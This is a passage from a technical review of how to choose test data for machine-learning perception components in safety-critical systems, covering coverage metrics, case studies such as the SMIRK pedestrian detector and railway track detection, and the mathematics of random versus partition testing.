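A dataset with equal amounts of data for each combination of conditions, however, would differ greatly from ordinary driving. In the recordings used by *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 84% of the data come from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight, while 70% show dry roads, 25% wet roads and 5% snow or ice. If time of day and road surface were independent, twilight on snow or ice would make up 0.35% of the data, whereas an equal split across the nine combinations would give it about 11%.

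Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, assembled test sets for an object detector that covered all pairs, triples or groups of four labels. The detector's accuracy on these sets never matched its reported accuracy, and the stricter the coverage, the less the test data resembled the original data. They propose giving every cell a probability and drawing test images accordingly. They tried this on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians and had a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. When they drew all values equally often, the measured accuracy was clearly different. It came closer to the reported figure when they drew each value at its estimated frequency, and closer still when they also modelled how the values depend on one another, as height depends on age. The mismatch in frequencies matters for predicting accuracy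 in use, but not for finding failures.

Another possibility is to check frequency and coverage separately. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, do this for aircraft, following guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. They first compare the data for each condition with a target distribution, and then check whether the data cover the combinations. For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

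D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of a value and Q(x) its share in the dataset. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are not regulatory limits. With the driving frequencies above as the target, a dataset with equal numbers of day, night and twilight images would have a divergence of 0.55 and fail.

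A dataset can pass both checks more easily if each cell needs only one image. Adding 50 rare scenes to 10,000 representative images can fill 50 empty cells and hardly changes the frequencies. The checks conflict when a team wants hundreds of images in each rare cell, and the team would do better to keep two datasets in that case.

A dataset that covers all pairs may also miss failures that need three conditions at once. Nine images can cover all 27 pairs of values among three three-valued conditions, but only nine of the 27 triples. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes simulated scenes in which a detector found both a car and a pedestrian. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers changed from blue to white, the detector missed the car. When a white vehicle of another type then replaced the white car, the detector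 found the vehicle but missed the pedestrian. A larger k would cover more such combinations, but their number rises quickly: 20 conditions with three values each have 392,445 combinations of four. The same paper instead covers combinations of discrete conditions and adds an automatic search for failures over the continuous ones.

Images in the same cell can still differ in ways that matter. For example, a detector might miss a white car on a snow-covered road even though experts assumed it would find the car in front whenever the weather was sunny and the road straight. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) therefore treats the equivalence of images in a cell as a belief that holds only until a test contradicts it. Developers can then change the component, split an existing value (for example, by separating white cars from others), or add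 a condition such as snow on the road.

Cheng and Yan prove that splitting a value requires relatively few extra tests. With 20 three-valued conditions, it adds 57 pairs to the original 1,710, and six well-chosen images can cover any that are missing if no constraints exclude the combinations needed. But their rule is too strict for most detectors, because a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians everywhere will eventually produce contradictory results in every cell. Wiesbrock and Großmann's version seems more practical because it would divide a cell further only if the probability of failure differs within it.

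Stefani and colleagues review several metrics for continuous quantities, such as distance or speed, that do not use cells. One draws a boundary around all the data, so it does not detect gaps inside. Another draws a sphere around every data point and can give coverage above 100%. A third estimates how densely the data fill each region. It seemed the most promising because it can locate sparse regions.

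The most serious limitation is still that coverage measures miss conditions nobody put on the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a check by de Gelder and colleagues that measures how much of the recorded driving fits the defined categories, as well as how much of the ODD the recordings cover. If 3% of the driving fits no category, someone should look at it and extend the list. This will not catch everything, because a road covered in wet leaves still fits "sunny, straight, wet" and would not be flagged.

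### Situation coverage

Researchers at the University of York have developed a related measure called situation coverage. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) describes it as the proportion of situations a system could conceivably encounter that are included in its tests. Since nobody can list every situation, testers choose a few aspects of a situation and cover the combinations of their values. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applied this to a simulated drone that surveys a mine, using five aspects with two values each (lighting, for example, was either normal or totally dark), which gave 32 situations. The tests detected three faults that the researchers had built into the drone. However, these faults were drastic (one delayed the detection of people by three seconds), and the researchers did not compare their method with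 another.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies situation coverage to damaged or impaired cameras in cars. It lists 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing, ageing, usage, environment and interaction with other systems. Each factor has two or three states. For example, a lens may have no significant scratches, tolerable ones, or ones that impair detection. Removing contradictory combinations left 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations for the five groups, respectively.

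That makes 252 situations in total, whereas combining the groups with one another would give more than 80 million. However, the grids omit combinations of factors from different groups. For example, no situation combines lens scratches (usage) with low light (environment), although scratches may well be worse at night. Covering pairs across all 22 factors would include that combination, but it would not guarantee every triple within a group, which the grids do guarantee.

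Shahbeigi and colleagues use the situations to write requirements rather than to choose test images. A requirement might state that the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away in every situation in a given set. A team could then collect test data for each situation. They report no experiment in their position paper, and they leave open how to decide which situations matter most.

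### Whether higher coverage exposes more failures

Hawkins and Alexander compared situation coverage with random testing on a simulated car with hand-written driving rules. Their test generator produced random maps, and the coverage-guided version ran only those that filled one of 216 cells for the first time. Given the same computing time, it filled about 80% of the cells, while the purely random version filled 36%. Both versions found all seven faults the researchers had built in. Each coverage-guided map revealed 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for each random map. When the researchers varied coverage, it explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

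This test was undemanding because the chosen faults were easy to trigger, and about a third of runs ended in an accident even without any of them. The guided version had a clearer advantage, of 16 percentage points, on two faults that occurred only during overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature systems, whose remaining faults are harder to find.

In a larger experiment, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. It combined five distortions of the photograph, such as blur, with five distortions of the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. The analysis then covered only questions that a model answered correctly without distortion and with each distortion alone. On these questions, two Qwen models failed on fewer than 0.6% of the combinations,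 but 26% to 29% of the questions had at least one combination that made the model fail.

Because Wan and Wang had run every combination, they could calculate how many of these vulnerable questions a tester would have found with only 25 combinations per question:

| How the tester chooses the 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover all pairs of types and strengths | 53% | 57% |
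| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from failures of other models | 80% | 80% |

Covering pairs therefore exposed more failures than random choice with the same amount of testing. But starting with the strongest distortions worked better, and choosing tests based on where other models had failed worked better still. The figures for pairs are averages over 64 different selections. For Qwen2.5-VL, individual selections found between 41% and 61% of the vulnerable questions, although each covered every pair. Two datasets that both cover every pair may thus differ considerably in the failures they expose.

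Artificial distortions differ from weather and traffic, so the percentages may not carry over to a pedestrian detector. The ranking still supports Sahu and Carlan's expectation that defect-based testing works best when defects recur, because the learned order helps only if different models share weaknesses. Wan and Wang estimate that collecting the results from other models needed to learn this order takes between 327,000 and 420,000 queries, so the method mainly suits teams that have already tested earlier versions thoroughly.

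## Case studies of structured test-data collection

Sahu and Carlan tried their four steps on two small systems, one that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car and one that marks the railway track in images from a train. They took their metrics from nn-dependability-kit, the toolbox behind the example with six motorway photographs.

### Stop signs and railway track

The stop-sign images came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Sahu and Carlan chose the false negative rate as the fitness function because missing a stop sign may cause a worse accident than stopping for no reason. None of the scenarios in the dataset had the label "snow", so they added artificial snow to the images and ran the component again.

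Sahu and Carlan also measured neuron coverage, which applies k-projection coverage to the network instead of the scene. It treats each neuron in one layer as either on or off and counts how many of the four possible combinations occur for each pair of neurons. They altered images until every combination had occurred. Finally, they attacked the component with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel slightly to push the network towards a chosen wrong answer, in this case "stop sign".

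The railway images came from RailSem19, a set of 8,500 pictures taken from trains and trams. Sahu and Carlan trained a network on 4,200 of them and tested it on 1,000 others. They then added artificial fog to all the test images and, separately, Gaussian noise. The noise changes every pixel value by a random amount, as a poor sensor might.

| Component | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Unaltered | 3.33% of stop signs missed |
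| Stop signs | With artificial snow | 32.6% of stop signs missed |
| Stop signs | Altered to fill missing neuron patterns | 98.33% of stop signs missed |
| Stop signs | Attacked | 25.82% wrongly read as stop signs |
| Railway track | Unaltered | mIoU of 57.68% |
| Railway track | With artificial fog | mIoU of 43.87% |
| Railway track | With Gaussian noise | mIoU below 5% |

The paper contains a few minor errors that don't affect the direction of the results. The score with Gaussian noise is 4.83% in a table but 4.93% in the text, the score without it appears as both 57.68% and 57.89%, and Sahu and Carlan write that the false negative rate "dropped" to 32.6% when it rose. A bigger problem is that they don't report how many stop-sign images the percentages are based on, so readers can't work out how precise the percentages are.

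The railway image dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud, not fog. The 20 labels that Sahu and Carlan give as examples all name parts of the scene, such as fences, people and rails.

Adding fog to the list would have lowered coverage only a little. If each of those 20 labels can be present or absent, fog forms 40 new pairs with them, none of which the dataset covers. Coverage would then be 712/754, or 94%, so a team with a target of 90% would have accepted a dataset with no foggy images. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that they chose the labels by hand and that a trustworthy figure would require all the labels relevant to the ODD.

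### How much the altered images prove

Sahu and Carlan conclude that the metrics have the potential to uncover critical scenarios. The fog result gives this some support. They added fog to the same 1,000 images, so the loss of 14 percentage points must come from the fog, not from harder scenes. It is less clear that the missing label contributed much to the loss. They could have checked this by adding artificial rain, since the dataset already covered rain. If rain had caused the same loss, the missing label would explain very little.

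Most kinds of image damage make a network perform worse, whether or not they can occur in the ODD. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a tenth of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1) lowered the score by 53 points, nearly four times as much as fog did. Judged by the fitness function alone, the noisy images are much better test data than the foggy ones, even though trains run in fog and may never have a camera that noisy.

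The 98.33% figure is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the component is extremely fragile, or that the altered images no longer look much like stop signs to anyone. Sahu and Carlan warn that attacks are artificial and that developers should check whether such inputs could occur in the ODD, but they report no such check for their own images.

They altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones. They would expect a team on a real project to gather data on a test track or in operation, and they leave open whether synthetic data could replace it. The studies therefore skipped the most expensive part of the process. The studies also had no random sample for comparison. Sahu and Carlan could have tested the network on another 1,000 randomly chosen railway images and looked at what kinds of failure appeared.

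Neither study produced a dataset that is adequate by the paper's own definition, because neither specified which defect classes are safety-critical. Sahu and Carlan plan to build the argument for adequacy in future work. They added a runtime monitor to the stop-sign component, which reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9% among the images the monitor let through.

### Retinal images and road tunnels

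*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes how two companies used the toolbox in 2019 and 2020. Ubotica was developing a network to find signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. ISSD wanted to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels.

Neither project measured how well the data covered the operating conditions. The retinal images had too few labels to do this, and Sahu and colleagues argued that tunnel conditions vary little enough for developers to manage the variety by hand. Both reasons are understandable, but retinal photographs can differ by camera and by patient, and without labels nobody can tell which kinds are missing. The tunnels also varied somewhat, since snow and haze can reach the cameras near the entrances.

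The projects measured neuron coverage in a layer of the retinal network with 512 neurons. These form 130,816 pairs, each with four combinations of on and off, for a total of 523,264 combinations. During training, coverage rose to about 60% and then fell to about 34%. Sahu and colleagues took the low final value as a sign that the network needed only some of its neurons, and Ubotica removed 74% of the network. Predictions then took less than half the time, and accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 76.9%.

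That average hides a drop in accuracy on diseased eyes, where accuracy matters most, from 63.0% to 59.1%. Accuracy on healthy eyes rose from 83.0% to 83.2%. The smaller network would miss 39 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. Sahu and colleagues comment only on the overall figure.

The retinal study treated missing neuron patterns as a property of the network, whereas the stop-sign study treated them as a gap in the test data. If thousands of real retinal photographs produce only a third of the possible patterns, many of the rest may never occur with real photographs. Images built to produce them could be just as unrealistic, which may help to explain why the stop-sign component missed nearly all of its altered signs.

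In the tunnel project, 40 images covered 25.4% of the neuron combinations and 509 images covered 25.6%. Because coverage barely changed when the dataset became more than twelve times as large, the metric gives a team little guidance on what to collect.

Adding noise to the images was more informative. With Gaussian noise, the retinal network's confidence fell by about half on diseased eyes but only a tenth on healthy ones. With salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, it fell by about 80% on healthy eyes and 5% on diseased ones. The developers suspected that Gaussian noise blurs the lesions, while the dots look like small lesions. They did not test this explanation, but it is specific enough to test.

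The tunnel network lost 95% of its confidence on average under every kind of noise. ISSD retrained it with noisy images, and the best of the new versions still lost between 92% and 94.5%. Yet the finished system did well on 32 minutes of test video, as this comparison with ISSD's older software shows:

| | Older software | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicles found (of 97) | 78 | 97 |
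| Pedestrians found (of 186) | 180 | 186 |
| False alarms | 57 | 27 |

A large loss under artificial noise need not mean poor performance on real images, though half an hour of video may have contained little noise. The sample is also small. A system that misses 3% of stationary vehicles would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 97. Sahu and colleagues credit the toolbox with making the networks more accurate and robust. However, the older software used conventional image processing, so the improvement may be due to the neural network itself, and nobody built a version without the toolbox for comparison.

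### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg and colleagues derived the data requirements for SMIRK from its safety requirements. They wrote 20 data requirements in four groups. The data had to be relevant (for example, taken from the car's point of view), complete, balanced by age and gender, and accurately labelled. To be complete, the data had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, seen from all angles, standing, walking and running, and both partly and fully visible. A table linked the data requirements to the safety requirements they served, so a reviewer could see why each one was included.

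Scripts then produced the images according to a grid. A pedestrian crossing the road could start at one of ten distances, move at one of four speeds and take one of seven angles, from the left or the right, which makes 560 scenarios. In another 56, the pedestrian moved along the road. Combining these 616 scenarios with eight human figures gave 4,928. A further 100 showed simple shapes such as cones and cubes, which the component should not mistake for people.

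The team also had to decide whom the dataset should represent. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 23% of the population and 27% of pedestrians in accidents with vehicles, but only 12% of those killed. The corresponding shares for adult men are 39%, 31% and 57%. Borg and colleagues aimed for a mix similar to that of the people killed, but with more women for fairness. The result was 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women, which is also the mix produced by using each of the simulator's eight figures equally often. An operational profile would not follow any of these statistics, because it depends on which pedestrians cars encounter.

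Two precautions made the test results more credible. The team kept all frames from each video sequence in the same set when dividing the development data into training and validation sets, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network carried out the final verification.

They reported results for the whole verification dataset and for eight slices of it: near, distant, running, walking, partly visible, male, female and child pedestrians. The detector alone missed 2.1% of all pedestrians. It missed 16% of partly visible pedestrians, which were also a weak point on the internal test data. These pedestrians probably account for all 165 of its misses within 50 metres.

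The slices also show that 2,546 of the runtime monitor's 2,762 extra misses involved the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The complete system missed 3.8% of his images but only 0.1% of those showing the businesswoman. Perhaps his clothes were too unlike anything in the training data. Borg and colleagues list distant children and partly visible pedestrians among the system's known weaknesses but don't mention the construction worker, although road workers are an obvious group for a car to detect.

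Despite this, the system met all its limits. With the monitor, it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, against a limit of 7%. (The team divided by all images; dividing by only those with pedestrians gives 3.4%.) The limits are harder to justify than the measurements. For example, the requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres reuses a number from an example in the guidance the team followed. The team then confirmed by experiment that the number suited SMIRK, which shows that the target is achievable but not that meeting it makes the system safe.

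The tests for ghost braking were much weaker than those for missed pedestrians. A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it, and the only objects in the two test datasets that could fool the detector were spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids. A real country road has signposts, animals and bushes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

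They also tested the complete braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios selected to cover pairs of conditions, and in 13 with simple shapes. They then repeated the scenarios with every numerical parameter randomly changed by up to 10%, so even this highly structured study included some random testing. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The detector had worked correctly, so no test on single images could have revealed this failure.

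The project took two years and produced 34 pieces of safety evidence and 185 gigabytes of data. Borg and colleagues conclude that even an ODD as restricted as SMIRK's leads to a large safety case. They consider systematic grids a necessary starting point and expect automated searches for failures to be a useful complement, but they did not try any other way of choosing the data.

### Checking a dataset against written requirements

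A team can also check whether a dataset meets its specification without running any model on it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) gives a driver-assistance example based on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. One requirement in the example is that the training and validation data contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels, and the check shows that 1,500 images were missed during labelling.

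Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, so an image with 70.0% hidden passes and one with 70.1% fails. The engineers also use their experience to guess likely errors. For example, a detector may mistake shadows for obstacles or miss pedestrians in strong contrasts of light. To cover such cases, Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding generated scenes with difficult shadows to the test data.

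Checks like these take little effort and catch real mistakes, but they depend entirely on the requirements. For example, 10,000 labelled images of empty motorways at noon would satisfy the first check. Abbaspour and colleagues say reviewers should verify that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but their example gives no calculation for reviewers to follow. The 70% limit could also remove useful test data, since SMIRK's results suggest that partly visible pedestrians are among the hardest to detect. The example includes no model results, so it is unclear whether a dataset that passes the checks would expose more failures than one that fails them.

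### Recent cases from aviation and rail

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a component that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. Its operational design domain (ODD) requires, among other things, that the runway is fully visible and that the aircraft is within the normal approach path of exactly one runway. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public dataset, met these conditions, and the researchers removed the other 36% before training. They also avoided splitting the images at random, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that doing so would have leaked information from the training data to the validation data.

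Without checking, the dataset's size would have given a false impression of how well the data matched the intended use. A newer version makes this check easier. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), it covers hundreds of major airports with several runways, and its labels show whether each runway falls within the ODD or an extended version of it.

Two studies from the German Aerospace Center concern systems that warn pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. In work on matching data to a target distribution, Stefani and colleagues tried the chi-squared test, which European guidance lists as a suitable method, but found it unsuitable for their large datasets. The test squares the difference between the observed and expected number of records in each category, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results.

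Suppose half of all encounters should involve a climbing aircraft, but 50.2% do. With 10,000 records, the chi-squared statistic is 0.16, far below the usual threshold of 3.84, and the dataset passes. With a million records and the same share, the statistic is 16, and the dataset fails even though the difference is still trivial. This problem became plain when Stefani and colleagues applied the test to real quantities of data, though someone reading the guidance might not have noticed it. They therefore used the Kullback–Leibler divergence together with Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size. In this example, dividing the statistic by the number of records and taking the square root gives a V of 0.004 in both cases.

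In the other study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine coverage. They describe an encounter between two aircraft by five variables, including the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest. They divide each variable into ranges and require at least one data point for every relevant combination. They use the laws of motion to exclude many combinations. For example, if two aircraft are a few seconds from their closest point, only small differences in altitude can still lead to a collision. Their method reduces the space that needs testing by roughly 60% and lists the regions that the existing 1.97 million records don't cover.

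Engineers can use fewer such shortcuts for a camera-based component, since no simple equation determines which combinations of fog, clothing and background are harmless. The method also excludes categorical variables unless engineers can express them on a scale, as they might by measuring fog as visibility in metres. Even where the method works, the paper describes coverage as "a structural prerequisite for, rather than a guarantee of, correct behavior".

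*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) notes that public railway datasets are still limited in size and representativeness, and that researchers lack agreed ways to evaluate components on them. It provides new data and test procedures for five tasks, including track detection. Researchers could use these to repeat the RailSem19 study with images that are new to the original network, though a general benchmark may not include the particular weather conditions that a given railway needs to test.

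### The missing comparison

SMIRK is one case, but it is enough to show that a team can trace its test data back to safety requirements, and it gives other teams an idea of the effort involved. The published results also document a specific weakness, the construction worker, though another method might have found it too.

To show that one way of collecting data is better than another, a team has to try both with the same budget. For the railway component, it could spend half its budget on photographs of track in fog and other missing conditions and half on random frames from ordinary journeys, then run the same network on both sets. Counting individual failures would unfairly favour the targeted set, since 300 failures in fog may have a single cause. The team should instead count the kinds of failure in each set and judge how dangerous each kind is and how often it would occur in use.

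None of these case studies made such a comparison. Most also come from the developers of the method or toolbox used, who could choose examples that suited it. SMIRK is a partial exception, because Borg and colleagues followed a framework that others had designed. But they wanted to find out whether they could complete a safety case with it, which did not require collecting a second dataset in a different way.

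## Mathematical comparisons of random and structured testing

The case studies do not show whether a structured dataset finds more failures than a random one of the same size. Software engineers have argued about this for ordinary programs since the late 1970s. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the argument to a 1978 book that recommended random testing for the final test of a program and a 1979 book that called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests. Much of the later argument is mathematical, because probability theory can deal with any arrangement of failures, while an experiment covers only the programs tested.

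### The chance of finding a failure

Let θ be the failure rate, the share of inputs on which the component fails. One random test misses the failures with probability 1 − θ, so the chance that n independent random tests find at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

In partition testing, subdomain i has its own failure rate θ_i and receives n_i tests. The chance is then

P(partition) = 1 − ∏ (1 − θ_i)^(n_i),

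where ∏ stands for the product over all subdomains. For a fair comparison, the n_i must add up to n.

Suppose a component fails on 100 of 10,000 possible inputs, and the tester can afford 100 tests.

| Where the 100 tests go | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 63.4% | 1.0 |
| Ten in each of ten equal subdomains, one of which contains all the failures | 65.1% | 1.0 |
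| Ten in a subdomain of 200 that contains all the failures, 90 in the rest | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| Ten in a subdomain of 200 that contains no failures, 90 in the rest | 60.3% | 0.9 |
| 90 in a subdomain of 200 that contains no failures, ten in the rest | 9.7% | 0.1 |

Dividing the inputs into ten equal parts hardly helps, even though all the failures are in one part. A good guess about where the failures are helps a great deal, since a tester would need about 690 random tests to have a 99.9% chance of finding one. If the tester guesses badly and runs 90 tests in the wrong part, the chance of finding a failure is about the same as with ten random tests.

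The table also shows that a tester can act on a suspicion without committing most of the tests to it. Putting 90 of the 100 tests into the suspected subdomain beats random testing only if the suspicion has at least a 59% chance of being right. If only ten tests go there, an 8% chance is enough, because ten tests will almost certainly find the failures if they are there, and the other 90 can still search the rest of the input domain.

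In these formulas, the tester can draw the same input twice. This makes little difference unless the tests cover a large share of the possible inputs. With 100 different inputs, the chance in the first row would be 63.6% instead of 63.4%.

### Why dividing the inputs helped so little

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random and partition testing in simulations. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 subdomains of random size and, for partition testing, ran one test in each. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of having a failure rate of at least 98%; otherwise, its failure rate was below 4.9%. Partition testing did only slightly better, even though this arrangement seems to favour it, since a single test in a subdomain with a high failure rate nearly always reveals a failure. Because 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, random testing is more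 cost-effective if a partition test costs over 28% more than a random one.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with other settings. They varied the number of subdomains, the number of tests in each, the share of bad subdomains and how bad these were. Partition testing always did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

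Suppose a random input is equally likely to fall into any of k subdomains, all the failures are in one of them, and the tester runs one test in each. The bad subdomain then has a failure rate of kθ, which is also the chance that partition testing finds a failure. If θ is 1% and there are ten subdomains, that chance is 10%, compared with 9.6% for ten random tests. With 100 subdomains, it is 100%, compared with 63% for 100 random tests. Partition testing therefore has a large advantage only when the number of subdomains approaches 1/θ, so that almost every input in the bad subdomain causes a failure. For a program that fails on one input in 100,000, that would take tens of thousands of subdomains.

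Testers had usually justified partition testing by uniformity, meaning that the inputs in a subdomain either all pass or all fail, so one test per subdomain is enough. Hamlet and Taylor object that establishing such uniformity amounts to proving whether the program is correct, which would make the tests unnecessary. Uniformity also mattered less than expected in their simulations, where making the bad subdomains much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

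It mattered more whether random tests seldom reached the failure-prone subdomains. In the original model, partition testing found a failure 68% of the time and random testing 58%. When Hamlet and Taylor made inputs from failure-prone subdomains rarer, the figures were 71% and 48%. In another simulation, random tests almost never reached 24 subdomains. Partition testing was clearly better if each of these had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was better, because most of the partition tests then went to subdomains that usually contained no failures.

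Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing does better only when it puts more tests where the program can fail. They consider a few subdomains with very high failure rates more useful than many tidy ones with ordinary rates. For the driving recordings mentioned earlier, a coverage grid that gives each combination of lighting and road surface an equal share of the tests would sample twilight on snow or ice about 30 times as heavily as random testing. This helps if detectors do badly at twilight on snow. If they do badly on something common that is not in the grid, such as pedestrians carrying umbrellas, the grid has no advantage and may do worse.

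Hamlet and Taylor suggest "suspicion testing" instead, which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. Their examples include code by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failures, code that changed late in the project, and code that makes its designer uneasy. A team with a pedestrian detector could similarly list conditions with few training images, conditions in which the previous version failed, images on which the labellers disagreed, and anything that changed when the team replaced the camera.

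### Passing tests aimed at known faults

Tests that are good at finding failures can be poor evidence that few failures remain. Suppose the component in the table fails on 100 inputs in fog and on 50 others scattered elsewhere. Ten fog tests expose the problem in fog, and the developers fix it completely. The same tests now pass, and ten new fog tests would too. These results confirm the repair but give no information about performance outside fog, where the component still fails on 50 inputs.

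Hamlet and Taylor say that subdomains designed around particular faults "put themselves out of business" in this way. Developers usually release software when their tests stop finding failures, and by then the most productive tests have lost most of their value. This is a problem for anyone who collects data as Sahu and Carlan propose and then treats a good score on the same dataset as evidence of safety. That evidence needs to come from other data, preferably a fresh random sample. Choosing the sample's size is a problem of estimating failure rates.

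Hamlet and Taylor still call partition testing an essential part of software development. They particularly recommend it for finding catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that random tests would miss them and they would be discovered only in use. A tester can work backwards from a catastrophe to the inputs that could cause it, and test those.

### Proportional sampling

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared random and partition testing with formulas instead of simulations. They found that partition testing may be better than random testing, equal to it or many times worse, depending on where the failures are. But it is never worse if all subdomains are the same size and receive the same number of tests, so a tester with no suspicions about where the failures are can still divide the inputs safely.

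Real subdomains are seldom the same size, so Chen and Yu generalised the rule in 1994. In proportional sampling, each subdomain receives tests in proportion to its size: if it contains 9% of the inputs, it gets 9% of the tests. The proof that this can't do worse than random testing takes only a few lines. Let s_i be subdomain i's share of all inputs, so that n_i = n·s_i. The chance that partition testing finds nothing is

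∏ (1 − θ_i)^(n·s_i) = [∏ (1 − θ_i)^(s_i)]^n.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the subdomains' pass rates. For random testing, the corresponding quantity is 1 − θ, which is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional sampling is never more likely than random testing to find no failures. The two means are equal only if all the subdomains have the same failure rate.

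Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. Any allocation that gives one subdomain more than its share will perform worse than random testing if the failures are in other subdomains.

The guarantee is worth having, but the gain over random testing is often small. In the example with 10,000 inputs, proportional sampling puts two tests into the suspected subdomain of 200 and 98 into the rest. If the suspicion is right, the chance of finding a failure rises from 63.4% to 75%. If it is wrong, the chance stays at 63.4%. Putting ten tests into the suspected subdomain and 90 into the rest would give a 99.9% chance if the suspicion is right and 60.3% if it is wrong. A tester with even a modest reason for suspicion should prefer this allocation.

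Exact proportions often require fractions of a test. For such cases, Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that gives every subdomain one test, then repeatedly adds a test to the subdomain with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs. For recordings that are 84% day, 9% night and 7% twilight, exact proportions for 15 tests would be 12.6, 1.35 and 1.05, and the procedure gives 12, 2 and 1. Rounding removes the guarantee, but in simulations about 99% of such approximate allocations still did better than random testing on average.

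In 1998 Simeon Ntafos, Duran's co-author, argued that proportional sampling makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one and isn't cost-effective. In his simulations it differed little from random testing, and 3,900 additional tests raised the chance of finding a failure only from 93% to 99.95%. Chen and colleagues reply that a chance of 93% couldn't rise much further, and that in a safety-critical system the difference "may mean life and death". They also say they never called proportional sampling the best possible method, only a safe choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are.

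Both sides are partly right. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, proportional sampling with one test in each of many equal subdomains did about 7.5% better than random testing on average and 27% better at most, which supports the view that the gain is small but real. Some of this gain probably comes from spreading the tests evenly, which is also the idea behind adaptive random testing.

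### Failure rates that nobody knows in advance

Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to partition testing because they treated the failure rates as known. Gutjahr modelled them as random variables because nobody knows them before testing.

For example, suppose there are ten subdomains, and one of them contains 99.9% of the inputs. For each subdomain, independently, there is a 1% chance that the component fails on all its inputs and a 99% chance that it fails on none. Ten random tests nearly always land in the large subdomain, so they all succeed or fail together, and the chance of finding a failure is about 1%. Running one test in each subdomain raises that chance to 9.6%, because the ten outcomes are independent. Replacing every uncertain failure rate with its average of 1% would give 9.6% for both methods and hide the difference.

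Gutjahr proved that if the subdomains' failure rates are independent and have the same average, partition testing can be up to k times as likely to find a failure as random testing, where k is the number of subdomains. The advantage is greatest when the subdomains differ widely in size and the program processes the inputs within each one similarly. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also concluded in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some earlier claims that partition testing is inefficient were wrong.

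This seems the most relevant theoretical result for a car's camera, because some operating conditions are far more common than others. Gutjahr's assumption of equal average failure rates may even be too cautious, because a network's training data usually includes fewer images of rare conditions, and the network is likely to fail more often on them.

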